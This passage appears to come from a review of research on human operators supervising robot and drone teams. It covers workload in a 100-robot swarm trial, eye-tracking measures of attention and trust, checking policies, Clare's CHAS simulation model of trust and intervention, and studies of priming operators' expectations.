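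Hunt and colleagues suggest that large changes shock operators into a mental reset. They recommend adding robots gradually and, where possible, removing them in large groups. That advice is premature. They report no significance tests. They also predicted that large changes would move ratings further from the baseline, but the differences shrank. The small-change results also have a simpler explanation. People who have just given a rating of 5 may stay close to it when the next swarm looks much the same, which would push ratings up after a decrease and down after an increase. The steady accuracy after small changes fits this explanation. Because the clips lasted only seven seconds, the studies can't show whether any residual effect would last long enough to matter in a real mission.

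### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports a field study of two people who took turns commanding a swarm of ground robots and drones at an Army urban training site in November 2021. The study was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and mostly directed robots in groups, for example by ordering surveillance of a building and letting the software choose the drones. Shifts lasted one to three and a half hours.

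Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached overload, and none were low enough to count as underload. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise the team of robots.

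Workload peaks depended on more than the number of robots. On a day when visitors came to watch, one commander launched as many vehicles as possible and was overloaded in 16% of workload estimates during the first 35 minutes, compared with 5% afterwards. But the longest continuous overload in the trial, just over four minutes, came the next day during a communications failure, before any large group of vehicles had launched.

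The 3% figure is uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, even though the job depends heavily on vision. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The sensor-based estimates also did not reliably separate stress from effort, and sometimes showed very high physical workload when the commander was barely moving. The commanders generally rated their own workload lower than these estimates did.

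The figure of a hundred robots also needs qualification, because some of the 103 different vehicles the commander deployed on the visitors' day were simulated, and they were not all active at once. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. A large team supported them by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and running the software that passed orders to the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the same programme divided the work more formally into five roles, including a swarm commander who planned the mission and a separate swarm operator. The trial therefore shows that one expert can direct a very large swarm with plenty of help, but it provides little evidence of how a newly trained operator would perform alone.

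Adding a second commander had mixed effects. In the final shift, the two divided the site between them. One said this lowered their workload because they trusted their partner to look after the other half. The second commander felt busier, partly because they had to explain what they were doing and work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary.

Trust in the software mattered even more. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not rely on the software to allocate vehicles automatically. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the software would assign either kind to a task. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones one by one, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else. In terms of fan-out,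 interaction time had risen sharply. One person can supervise a hundred robots only while they can safely leave the choice of robot to the software.

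## Attention: where operators look and what it reveals

Attention allocation is how an operator divides attention among vehicles, messages and parts of the screen during a mission. It differs from workload, because an operator can be fully occupied with one drone while ignoring three others, or can glance at all four in turn and still have capacity to spare. It also differs from situation awareness, because an operator can look at a drone on the map without noticing that it is off course, or know where it is without looking.

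Researchers usually record attention with an eye tracker, which follows the operator's gaze across the screen. The main measures are how often operators look at an area and what share of their time they spend looking at it.

Eye trackers can also test situation awareness. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, had five military helicopter pilots assign tasks to up to seven drones in a simulator. Pilots occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone. A pilot who knows where the drone is should look straight at it without having to search. The median response took 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three and 0.54 with four. Shillig and colleagues conclude that awareness dropped once pilots had more than two drones, but none of the differences was statistically significant.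 More informatively, pilots who confused two drones tended to look first at the one they had dealt with most recently.

### The cost of switching between robots

An operator who moves from one robot to another loses time choosing the next robot and then working out what it has been doing. This lost time reduces the number of robots one person can handle. In the earlier fan-out example, a drone worked alone for 240 seconds and then needed 60 seconds of attention, so one operator could run five. If each switch takes another 15 seconds, one operator can run only about four (240 / 75 + 1 = 4.2).

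In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues studied how people choose which robot to deal with next. In their simulator, an operator sent robots into an unmapped building to collect up to 22 objects in eight minutes. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. The operator dealt with one robot at a time, giving it a destination or correcting its route. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for inspecting camera images.

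Sixteen people each ran missions with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. Operators could have avoided the drop by leaving two of the eight robots outside, but only three people used fewer than eight. Operators tended to send too many in, then spent the last minute ordering out robots that had not collected anything. Crandall and colleagues attribute the lower scores at least partly to how operators divided their attention.

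### When checking less often makes sense

Suppose an operator supervises two robots, and either may stop without warning and stay stopped until the operator looks at it. Robot A stops about once an hour and robot B about four times. The operator has time for 30 checks an hour, with each robot's checks evenly spaced, and can restart a stopped robot instantly.

On average, a stoppage lasts half the time between checks, so if the operator checks A every four minutes, A loses about two minutes of work per stoppage. The table gives the working time lost per hour under four ways of dividing the checks.

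| Checks of A per hour | Checks of B per hour | Minutes lost by A | Minutes lost by B | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | 4.4 | 14.4 |

The best policy here is to check A, the more reliable robot, half as often as B. B stops four times as often as A but should get only twice as many checks, because each extra check saves less time than the one before. Under these assumptions, the best number of checks rises with the square root of the failure rate.

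Complacency means checking automation less often than one should because one trusts it too much. An operator who checks robot A ten times an hour is not complacent, even though A will sometimes sit idle for several minutes. An operator who checks it only three times an hour may be, and loses more time than someone who treats the two robots alike. Because even an operator who checks often enough can miss a failure, researchers need a standard for how often the operator should have looked, and evidence that the operator looked less because of trust, before they can diagnose complacency.

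The standard also depends on how much harm a failure does. If each minute lost by A mattered four times as much as a minute lost by B, the operator should check both equally often. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best checking strategy for a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This could happen if the operator must catch every failure within a fixed time, however rare failures are. Applying the model to earlier data showed that people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they would have with the best strategy.

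Real operators also have to learn the failure rates during the mission. Someone who rarely checks robot A will be slow to notice that it has become less reliable.

### Does less looking mean more trust?

Unlike a trust questionnaire, an eye tracker can record attention throughout a mission without interrupting it. If people check automation less when they trust it more, as Patton argues, researchers could infer trust from gaze.

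*Eye Tracking* (Lu and Sarter, 2019) tested this idea in a drone simulation. Participants monitored six video feeds for specified targets, helped by onboard automation that was either 95% or 50% reliable. The researchers also varied whether participants received information about its reliability. People looked at the less reliable automation more often and for longer. The reliability information could also affect their trust, and it changed how they searched, including how far their eyes jumped between points on the screen. Lu and Sarter conclude that eye tracking is a very promising way to infer trust.

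However, people also had a better reason to look when the automation was less reliable. On a yes-or-no question, automation that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so anyone trying to find the targets should check the video themselves. The gaze results could reflect lower trust, a sensible decision about where checking was worthwhile, or both. The gap between 95% and 50% reliability is also very large. The Army aviators described earlier used automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability, and a difference that small may not show up in gaze either.

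A better test changes how much people look while keeping the automation's reliability the same. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) did this in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, with students performing three tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square, managed the fuel in two tanks, and watched four engine gauges with the help of a warning light. The light was right 70% of the time, and all its errors were false alarms. Each student completed an easy and a hard 20-minute block, which differed in how often the target needed correcting. The analysis covered 34 people.

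In the hard block, students spent 46% of their time looking at the joystick task, up from 32% in the easy block. The share for the gauges and warning light fell from 13% to 11%. Trust in the warning system's performance also fell, from 44.2 to 41.6 on a scale from 5 to 60, which is the opposite of what would be expected if less looking meant more trust. Karpinsky and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2018 without the fuel task. In a 2020 experiment by Sato's group, the extra work lowered trust in the system's performance only when people perceived a high risk.

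Sato and colleagues suggest that students who looked at the gauges less misjudged the warning system because they had less information about it, but another part of their experiment casts doubt on this. They told half the students to beat their practice score on the joystick task and gave the other half a target worse than their practice score. The first group spent 10% of the time looking at the gauges and the second group 14%, but their average trust in the system's performance was almost identical, at 42.8 and 43.0. If looking less reduced trust, the first group should have trusted the system less.

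The harder joystick task also lowered this kind of trust only in the second group, although there was no clear evidence that its effect on gaze differed between the groups. The results also depended on the questionnaire. Ratings of how well students understood the system fell in the hard block, with no clear difference between the groups, while the Jian scale gave no clear evidence of any effect. The study used a cockpit-style task with one automated aid, so the exact figures may not carry over to robot teams, but it shows that a person's gaze can change with workload or instructions while their trust stays the same.

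Operators' deliberate checks may be easier to interpret than their glances. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report on a project funded by the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets and labelled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. Before accepting a label, students could open the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. The drones were always right, except that for one group of students, one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students in each group learned the drones' accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

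Students who had a faulty drone but no accuracy information or feedback trusted and checked all four drones about equally, so neither their trust nor their checking matched the drones' reliability. Shaw interprets the even ratings as a sign that the students judged the team as a whole. They may also have been unable to tell which drone was faulty, since without feedback they had to open photographs and spot the errors themselves. Either way, they wasted effort checking the three perfect drones and checked the faulty one too little. Students who received the information and feedback matched their trust more closely to each drone's reliability, but their accuracy improved only slightly.

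Researchers also use eye tracking to measure workload. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) reviews this use. Researchers who use gaze to measure trust therefore need to rule out changes in workload.

Where operators look also depends on which parts of the job the automation leaves to them. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared two ways of controlling a robotic arm to place a rock on a platform. With a joystick, the 16 participants spent 32% of their gaze time on the working end of the arm. With gaze-assisted supervisory control, that share fell to 8%, while the platform's share rose from 20% to 39%. A person steering the arm by hand has to watch it closely, so the difference is not evidence that participants trusted the supervisory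 system. The paper also notes that gaze shares alone do not establish a lower workload.

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) lists four factors that help to predict where supervisors look: how eye-catching an area is, how likely something is to happen there, how useful it would be to see it, and how much effort it takes to look. Trust in a robot mainly affects the second factor, because an operator who trusts the robot expects fewer failures. The other three can change while trust stays the same. Operators may also look away from bad news, as some did in Clare's 2013 experiment by turning to the chat window after their scores looked bad. Looking at a robot less is therefore reasonable evidence that an operator trusts it more only when the task, the workload, the display and the consequences of a failure are all the same.

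### Telling operators where to look

If operators divide their attention badly, software could work out a better division. Crandall and colleagues built a model of their building-search missions with four parts: how a robot's situation changes while the operator deals with it, how it changes while the operator ignores it, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which robot the operator chooses. They estimated the first three from the eight-robot missions in their first experiment. They then simulated missions under different rules for choosing robots and looked for the rule with the highest score.

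Each rule ranked the robots' possible situations in order of priority, with a separate ranking for each of the eight minutes. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there were about 110 billion (24⁸) possible rules, too many to test one by one, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The resulting rule gave low priority to sending more robots into the building in the last three minutes, which would prevent the common mistake in the first experiment. The model predicted that following the rule would raise the average eight-robot score by nearly three points.

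Twelve new people then ran eight-robot missions with three versions of the display. In Manual mode, they chose robots themselves. In Guided mode, the display highlighted the robots the rule recommended, but operators could choose any robot. In Auto mode, operators pressed "Next" and the software chose the robot, although they could switch off unwanted recommendations.

The predicted improvement did not appear. Average scores were slightly lower in Auto mode than in the other two modes, but the differences among the three were not significant. The statistical test treated the 36 missions as if 36 different people had run them, even though each person had used all three modes. This made any real difference harder to detect.

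The prediction failed partly because of a computer upgrade between the two experiments. The new mouse wheel was more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers corrected for this, but the model still predicted too many collected objects. Auto mode saved operators the effort of choosing a robot, but they spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each one than in Manual mode, partly because they had not chosen it and had to work out what it was doing. Once the researchers added the longer times to the model, its predictions fit the results.

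In Guided mode, operators' choices matched the rule about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in Manual mode and 30% for random choices. Nine of the 12 operators did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, but several said the highlights had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed. Eight liked Guided mode best and eight liked Auto mode least, although operators reported the lowest workload in Auto mode.

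Crandall and colleagues conclude that computed advice should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. The scores neither support nor contradict this, because no mode clearly did better. The stronger argument for guidance is that models of this kind break easily. If a new mouse can disrupt the predictions, a real mission will too, and an operator who is free to ignore bad advice can limit the damage. However, Auto mode lowered workload, which might matter more to an operator who is already overloaded.

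### Asking operators why they looked

Gaze alone cannot show why an operator looked somewhere, so Zhou and colleagues built Attune to collect operators' own explanations. It records an operator's gaze while they watch two robots, each filmed by three cameras. Afterwards, it replays selected moments when their gaze moved from one view to another. The operator explains why they left the first view and why they moved to the second, says whether the shift was deliberate or a reaction, and rates how clearly they remember it. A language model groups the explanations into patterns, which the operator can correct, and suggests explanations for further shifts. Attune is meant to help designers adjust robots' behaviour so that it draws attention when it should.

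Twelve people with no experience of such tools each tried it with eight minutes of recorded video. They were more likely to look across at the other robot when it was handling objects precisely than when it was driving around or idle, even after accounting for how long it spent on each activity. People who watched the same type of scene, such as a kitchen, agreed fairly closely on which actions drew their attention, but agreement was much weaker across all three types of scene. Half the participants ranked what the robots were doing as the main influence on their gaze, ahead of other visual cues and the task.

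Participants rated the summaries' helpfulness 5.9 out of 7 on average, but this does not show that the explanations were correct. Several participants were unsure whether they were remembering their reasons or inventing plausible ones after seeing what happened next. One could not tell whether the tool helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the explanations as reasons that participants endorsed, and do not claim to have found the true causes. They also did not systematically test the language model's accuracy.

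The setting may have changed what people looked at. The researchers asked participants to talk aloud to the robots so that they would stay engaged, and one participant said that speaking made it harder to recall later why they had shifted their gaze. Participants watched recorded video and could not intervene, so they had less reason than a real operator to watch for failures.

One participant's explanation, however, had little to do with trust. They became bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. From a gaze record alone, this boredom could be mistaken for trust, even though a stuck robot is often the one that most needs its operator.

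## A model of how expectations, trust and intervention interact

An operator who loses trust in the automated scheduler tends to intervene more. The interventions change how well the team performs, which changes how much the operator trusts the scheduler. Clare built a computer simulation of this cycle, the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model, so that designers could try out changes to training and displays before paying for experiments with people. He based it on the results of the earlier experiment with 30 operators, then used it to predict the outcome of his 2013 experiment.

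The model tracks the ground searched and the operator's perceptions, expectations, trust, interventions and workload, and updates them eight times per simulated second. It does not represent individual vehicles or targets.

### How fast the team searches

The search speed in the model has two parts. One is the speed at which the vehicles search without help. The other is "human value added", the amount by which the operator's interventions speed up or slow down the search. As the map fills, the vehicles spend more of their time over ground they have already covered, so Clare multiplies the total speed by the share of the map still unsearched:

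New cells per second = (automation speed + human value added) × unsearched cells / total cells

If the two speeds add up to a constant s, coverage after t seconds is:

Coverage = 1 − exp(−s × t / total cells)

Here exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The map has 4,150 cells and a mission lasts 1,200 seconds. Clare estimated from the mission with the obedient operator that the vehicles search 2.9 cells per second without human guidance. Since 2.9 × 1,200 / 4,150 is 0.839, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.839), or about 57%. The obedient operator's team covered 56.2%.

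Clare then fitted one search speed to all 60 missions, another to the 26 with the lowest coverage and a third to the 11 with the highest. The table compares the coverage that each speed implies with what the teams achieved.

| Missions | Fitted speed (cells per second) | Calculated coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient operator | 2.9 | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Lowest 26 | 2.4 | 50.0% | 53.2% |
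| All 60 | 3.6 | 64.7% | 61.7% |
| Highest 11 | 4.9 | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Subtracting 2.9 from each speed gives the human value added, which was −0.5 cells per second in the lowest missions, 0.7 on average and 2.0 in the highest. By this estimate, operators in the lowest group slowed their teams down overall.

The estimates are rough, however. Clare fitted the speeds to coverage throughout the mission, and the final scores alone imply somewhat different speeds. An average final coverage of 61.7% corresponds to 3.3 cells per second, which would reduce the average operator's contribution from 0.7 to 0.4. He also grouped the missions by their coverage, so the human value added includes any good or bad luck that helped put a mission in its group.

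### From performance to trust

Operators don't notice a change in search speed at once. In the model, the performance they perceive follows the actual rate of new cells with a delay of about 150 seconds, which also smooths out brief ups and downs. They compare it with the performance they expect, and their expectations drift towards what they see:

Change in expectation per second = (perceived performance − expectation) / 190

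The perceived performance gap is the shortfall as a share of the expectation:

Gap = (expectation − perceived performance) / expectation

An operator who expects five new cells per second but perceives four has a gap of 20%. Someone who expected only four would have no gap and no reason to lose trust.

The gap determines how capable the operator thinks the scheduler is, on a scale from 0 to 100%:

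Perceived capability = 1 / (1 + exp(12 × (gap − 0.13)))

Perceived capability falls along an S-shaped curve as the gap widens, from 83% when there is no gap to 50% when the gap is 13% and 12% when it is 30%. Clare chose this shape partly because earlier research suggested that trust falls quickly once reliability drops below a certain level.

Trust then moves towards perceived capability, but with a lag:

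Change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) / time constant

The lag represents trust inertia. Earlier experiments had found that an error does not always reduce trust immediately, and that trust can be slow to recover after a serious failure. Clare adapted this part of the model from Gao and Lee's 2006 model. A longer time constant means more inertia. He fitted a constant of 410 seconds to all the missions together and 60 seconds to the highest-scoring group.

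Suppose an operator's trust starts at 80% and the gap stays at 20%, so that perceived capability is 30%. After one minute, trust falls to about 73% with the longer time constant and 48% with the shorter one.

These equations can lower trust even when the scheduler has not got worse. The rate of new cells falls during every mission because less unsearched ground remains. Expectations lag by about three minutes, so they stay too high. If the vehicles search at a steady 2.9 cells per second, the gap settles at 190 × 2.9 / 4,150, or about 13%, and trust drifts towards 50%. In one test, Clare gave the simulated operator a tenth of the usual starting expectation. The team far exceeded it at first, but after about 450 seconds the operator was disappointed. A real operator may understand that any search slows as the map fills, and not blame the scheduler.

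### From trust to intervention

In the model, operators intervene by creating search tasks and asking for new plans. They create more search tasks when they trust the scheduler less:

Search tasks per two minutes = 1.9 + 6.1 / (1 + exp(8 × (trust − 0.25)))

An operator with 73% trust creates about 2.0 search tasks every two minutes, one with 48% trust creates 2.7, and one with no trust creates 7.3. Requests for new plans rise in proportion, at 1.1 per search task, because the vehicles don't take on a new search task until the operator accepts a plan that includes it.

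Another S-shaped curve converts search tasks into search speed:

Effect on search speed = −1 + 3 / (1 + exp(−2.4 × (search tasks per two minutes − 2.85)))

The operator has no net effect on the team's speed at about 2.5 search tasks every two minutes. Two search tasks in that time slow the team by about 0.7 cells per second, while five speed it up by almost the maximum of 2 cells per second.

Workload then limits the benefit. The model adds up the time for search tasks (2.8 seconds each), new plans (6.5 seconds each) and other duties, such as identifying targets and reading messages. The other duties take 30% of the operator's time at the start and less later. Interventions keep essentially their full effect as long as the operator is busy no more than 70% of the time. They keep 70% of it when the operator is busy 80% of the time, 10% at 90%, and none at 100%. An operator who begins with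 no trust is busy about 90% of the time at first, and therefore contributes about 0.2 cells per second instead of 2.

While workload is moderate, this cycle corrects itself. Slower searching widens the gap, trust falls, the operator intervenes more and the search speeds up again. Once the operator is overloaded, performance can keep falling, because poor performance prompts more interventions and each one helps less. An operator who learns late that performance has improved will also keep intervening for too long. When Clare removed the delay in perceiving performance, the model no longer reproduced the rises and falls in intervention that he had seen in real missions.

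The curve for search tasks has a serious flaw. It implies that an operator who creates no search tasks slows the team by one cell per second, to 1.9, and reduces coverage to about 42%. But the obedient operator created none, and the team covered 56.2%. Clare avoided the contradiction by setting human value added to zero when he simulated that mission. Something other than a lack of search tasks probably held back the lowest-scoring missions. For example, their operators took longer over each new plan than operators in the highest-scoring missions. The flaw matters because the model penalizes high trust largely through this curve.

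The curve linking trust to search tasks has weak support too. Nobody had measured trust in the earlier experiment, so Clare used operators' ratings of their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans instead. They gave these ratings after each mission on a scale of 1 to 5, and he divided them by five to get a percentage. Less satisfied operators did create more search tasks (a correlation of −0.39). But a rating of 1 converts to 20%, and nobody gave a 5, so he had no data for trust below 20% or above 80%. The trust level he fitted to the start of an average mission was 88%, which is above that range.

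### How well the model fits

The model closely reproduced the coverage curves of all three groups, explaining at least 97% of the variation over time (R² ≥ 0.97). This fit is only weak evidence about trust, because the one-line search formula, which doesn't include trust, explained 99% of the variation in the obedient operator's mission. The model reproduced operators' actions, a harder test, less well. It explained at most 40% of the variation in search tasks over time and 4% of the variation in new plans.

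Clare also fitted versions of the model to two other experiments. In one, 31 people flew busier ten-minute missions in the MIT simulator, with prompts to replan every 30 or 45 seconds. The shorter interval kept operators above 70% utilization for almost the whole mission, but their teams covered no more ground than with the longer one. This could be because operators were overloaded, or because the curve for search tasks flattens, so extra interventions add little once an operator is making many. The model reproduced the rate of search tasks much better in this experiment, explaining 78% of the variation with the shorter interval and 96% with the longer one.

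In the other experiment, pairs of people used a different simulator to supervise 24 robots searching a building for victims. They could take over a robot and steer it by hand. Those who did so least found the fewest victims, but those who did so most found no more than the middle group. Many participants said they could not trust the scheduler, complaining that robots revisited some places and left others unexplored. They also spent more time steering by hand in later trials, which fits the idea that falling trust leads to more intervention.

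Clare always adjusted the model's settings to match results he already had, and none of the three experiments recorded trust or expectations during the mission. The fitted settings are therefore not measurements of what operators thought. The fitted starting expectation was 4.0 cells per second for the lowest missions and 6.25 for the highest, but 9.8 for all missions together. For real averages, the overall figure could exceed both others only if operators in the remaining 23 missions had expected far more. More likely, several combinations of settings fit the data about equally well.

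The missing ratings came from the 2013 experiment, in which operators rated every two minutes how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to perform and how much they trusted the scheduler. Expectations were higher than perceived performance throughout, and trust fell as the gap grew to about 10%. The model produces the same pattern. But the ratings could also have fallen because the map was filling up, and the growing gap may not have caused the loss of trust, even though both occurred over the same 20 minutes.

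### The best level of initial trust

Clare ran the model with every starting level of trust from 0 to 100% and found that coverage was highest between about 25% and 50%. Operators in this range made 3.5 to 5.5 interventions every two minutes. Those with less trust intervened so often that they became overloaded, while those with more trust didn't correct the scheduler's mistakes.

He points out that "25–50% trust" has no practical meaning outside the model, since no questionnaire score corresponds to it. The prediction that some distrust helps is more useful, but it depends on the scheduler being imperfect. The MIT scheduler neglects remote parts of the map, so an operator who doubts it has something to fix. If a scheduler's plans were already close to optimal, interventions would only take up time, and the highest possible trust would be best.

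Trust should also be higher if interventions disrupt the automation. Clare tried a version of the model in which very frequent interventions harm the search, as they can with swarms that need time to settle. Operators with high trust did as well as before, because they rarely intervened. Coverage dropped sharply when initial trust was below 50%.

The best level of initial trust changes again if the designer's priority is workload. In another set of simulations, Clare found that initial trust had to be between 80% and 100% for half of the operators to stay below 70% utilization for the whole mission. That is well above the level that gave the best coverage. A designer who wants to "calibrate" trust with this model must therefore first decide whether ground covered or operators' spare capacity matters more.

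### Predictions made before the experiment

Clare used the model to predict the effects of three changes before testing them on people. Priming would give operators a favourable or unfavourable impression of the scheduler before the mission. A new performance display would show the team's coverage next to a high or low reference curve, presented as the performance of earlier operators. The display would also be either up to date or two minutes late.

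| Condition | Setting changed in the model | Predicted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No priming | None | 62.7% |
| Unfavourable priming | Initial trust 23% lower | 68.6% |
| Favourable priming | Initial trust 12% higher | 60.3% |
| Low reference line | None | 62.7% |
| High reference line | Initial expectation 56% higher | 67.5% |
| Display up to date | Delay in perceiving performance of 10 seconds | 66.1% |
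| Display two minutes late | Delay in perceiving performance of 130 seconds | 63.1% |

In the model, unfavourable priming lowers trust from the start, so operators create more search tasks. A high reference line raises expectations, which widens the gap between expectations and performance and lowers trust. A late display makes operators slower to notice that the search needs help.

The size of each effect depended on guesses about how people would react. The priming material consisted of comments by six earlier operators who were pleased with the scheduler and had rated their satisfaction 12% above average, and six who were displeased and had rated it 23% below. Clare assumed that reading their comments would shift a new operator's trust by the same percentages. For the reference line, he assumed that showing people the coverage curve of the best missions would raise their expectations by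 2.25 cells per second, the difference between the settings he had fitted to the best missions (6.25) and the worst (4.0).

In the model, none of these changes was the most effective way to cover more ground. When Clare varied each setting by 10%, initial trust changed final coverage by only about 3%. The scheduler's search speed was one of the two settings that affected coverage most. Clare chose trust, expectations and delay because he was studying the operator. In the experiment, the area-coverage results supported only the priming prediction, and only among frequent video-game players.

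### Trust in the best and worst missions

Clare based these predictions on a broader hypothesis that operators do better if they reach the right level of trust early. To test it, he compared the 17 missions with the highest coverage in the 2013 experiment (75.6% on average) with the 15 with the lowest (49.6%). Operators' trust started higher in the low-coverage missions, then fell until the two groups no longer differed significantly, while trust in the high-coverage missions stayed about the same. He concludes that operators in the low-coverage missions learned the scheduler's limits too late to catch up.

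The two groups' trust changed differently over time (p = 0.006), although their average trust over the whole mission did not differ significantly. This comparison can't show that lower trust caused the higher scores. Poor coverage may have caused the fall in trust, since the low scorers could see that large parts of the map were still unsearched. Skill could also explain both the lower trust and the higher scores, because a person who understands the scheduler well after training will expect less of it and will also know where to put search tasks. Each operator also flew two missions, so their trust at the start of the second may reflect how the first one went.

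Another result from the same experiment is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Among the 30 people who seldom or never played video games, Clare compared 15 who began with high trust and four who began with low trust. He found no significant difference in their coverage, search tasks or requests for new plans. With only four people in one group, he could easily have missed a real difference. But if early trust mattered as much as the comparison of missions suggests, it should have had some visible effect on how often these operators intervened.

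### Newer models of trust

Researchers have since built other models in which trust depends on expectations. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, update trust after each task a robot completes:

New trust = old trust + a × tanh(b × (performance − expectation))

The function tanh is another S-shaped curve, which limits how much one very good or bad result can change trust. The constants a and b set how quickly trust changes and how sensitive it is to the gap, and trust stays between 0 and 1. In the CHAS model, a lasting shortfall makes trust settle at a certain level. In this model, each disappointing task lowers trust further, so the operator will eventually lose all trust in a robot that keeps falling slightly short of expectations.

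Obi and colleagues used trust to assign tasks to robots, and found that this generally worked better in teams of ten people and ten robots than in smaller ones. However, the largest team also worked in the most difficult terrain, and the people were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people's trust follows the equation.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues did collect trust ratings in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025). Fifty-one people supervised a simulated robot team looking for 30 survivors, and chose how far the robots should spread out. A wide formation covered ground faster but was worse at confirming survivors than a narrow one. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5%. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and asked about their trust.

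The model represents the supervisor's expectations as half the average rate of finding survivors so far, and compares the recent rate with that. The recent rate can therefore drop to half the average before it falls short of expectations, so the model is less likely than CHAS to lower trust just because fewer survivors are left to find. The model also allows trust to fall faster than it rises, or the reverse, whereas trust in CHAS has the same inertia in both directions.

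Williams and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by how their trust changed. About 59% were "ambivalent", with trust that rose and fell at similar speeds. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8%, or about four people, were "optimistic". In each participant's second session, the worst prediction errors were smaller with a separate model for each group than with one model for everybody. If this holds for new people, software could work out which group a supervisor belongs to, then estimate their trust without constantly asking for ratings. But the researchers formed the groups from the same participants' first sessions, so they did not test this on anyone new. The pessimistic group's model also implausibly predicts lower trust when survivors are found a little faster, whether the search is going well or badly.

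Other models estimate trust from what people do. Obi and colleagues describe one by Xu and Dudek that treats trust as a hidden quantity that changes with the robot's performance and affects how likely the person is to intervene. Software can then infer trust from the person's interventions. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also treats trust as hidden and estimates it in real time, as people choose between letting a robot make a delivery and controlling it themselves. Its model includes the effect of what the robot communicates after a failure, such as an apology with a promise, an explanation or a denial.

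Models that infer trust from behaviour may overestimate it in operators like the overloaded one at MIT, who relied on the scheduler more when busy. Software that treats such reliance as trust could hand over even more work when the operator is already overloaded. The CHAS model calculates workload separately, but trust alone determines how often its simulated operators intervene, so they never leave the scheduler alone because they are too busy.

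## Prior expectations: what operators are told before they start

Operators form a view of the automation before their first mission, from a trainer, a manual or colleagues who have already used it. In the CHAS model, this view sets the operator's initial trust, which affects how often they intervene. Researchers call attempts to shift this initial trust "priming", a term they use for four different things.

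A trainer can tell operators how reliable the software is, and can frame the same figure favorably, as "right nine times in ten", or unfavorably, as "wrong one time in ten". A trainer can also pass on other users' opinions. Researchers sometimes show people cues unrelated to the software, such as pleasant or unpleasant pictures.

Only some of these influences give operators a reason to change their trust. A true reliability figure is a good reason to trust software more or less, and other users' opinions are some evidence about it. A picture is not evidence, and neither is a new wording of a figure the operator already knows. If a picture or new wording changes an operator's trust, it can improve the calibration of that trust only by luck.

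### Stating a reliability figure

Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, told people that an automated aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when it was always 75% reliable. People used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another. At first, each group expected the reliability it had been told. The people who had heard 90% corrected their estimates after the first day, but those who had heard 60% underestimated its reliability until the end. But the groups used the aid about equally.

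Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that low expectations have long-lasting effects. This may be because people usually underestimate how reliable automation is, as Patton reports. This would lower the 90% group's estimates towards the true reliability and keep the 60% group's estimates below it. People may also remember a figure when asked to estimate reliability, but not think of it when deciding whether to use the aid.

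An earlier report from the same university, *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), did find an effect on use. The researchers tested younger and older adults for the tractor maker Deere & Company, partly in a simulated warehouse where people received packages and dispatched trucks. Subtle differences in how the researchers described the automation changed what people expected of it and how much they depended on it. The effect lasted through some of the automation's successes and failures, then disappeared as people gained experience. By then they were judging the system by its errors when it raised an alarm. If this pattern holds for robot teams, what operators hear beforehand should matter most on their first missions.

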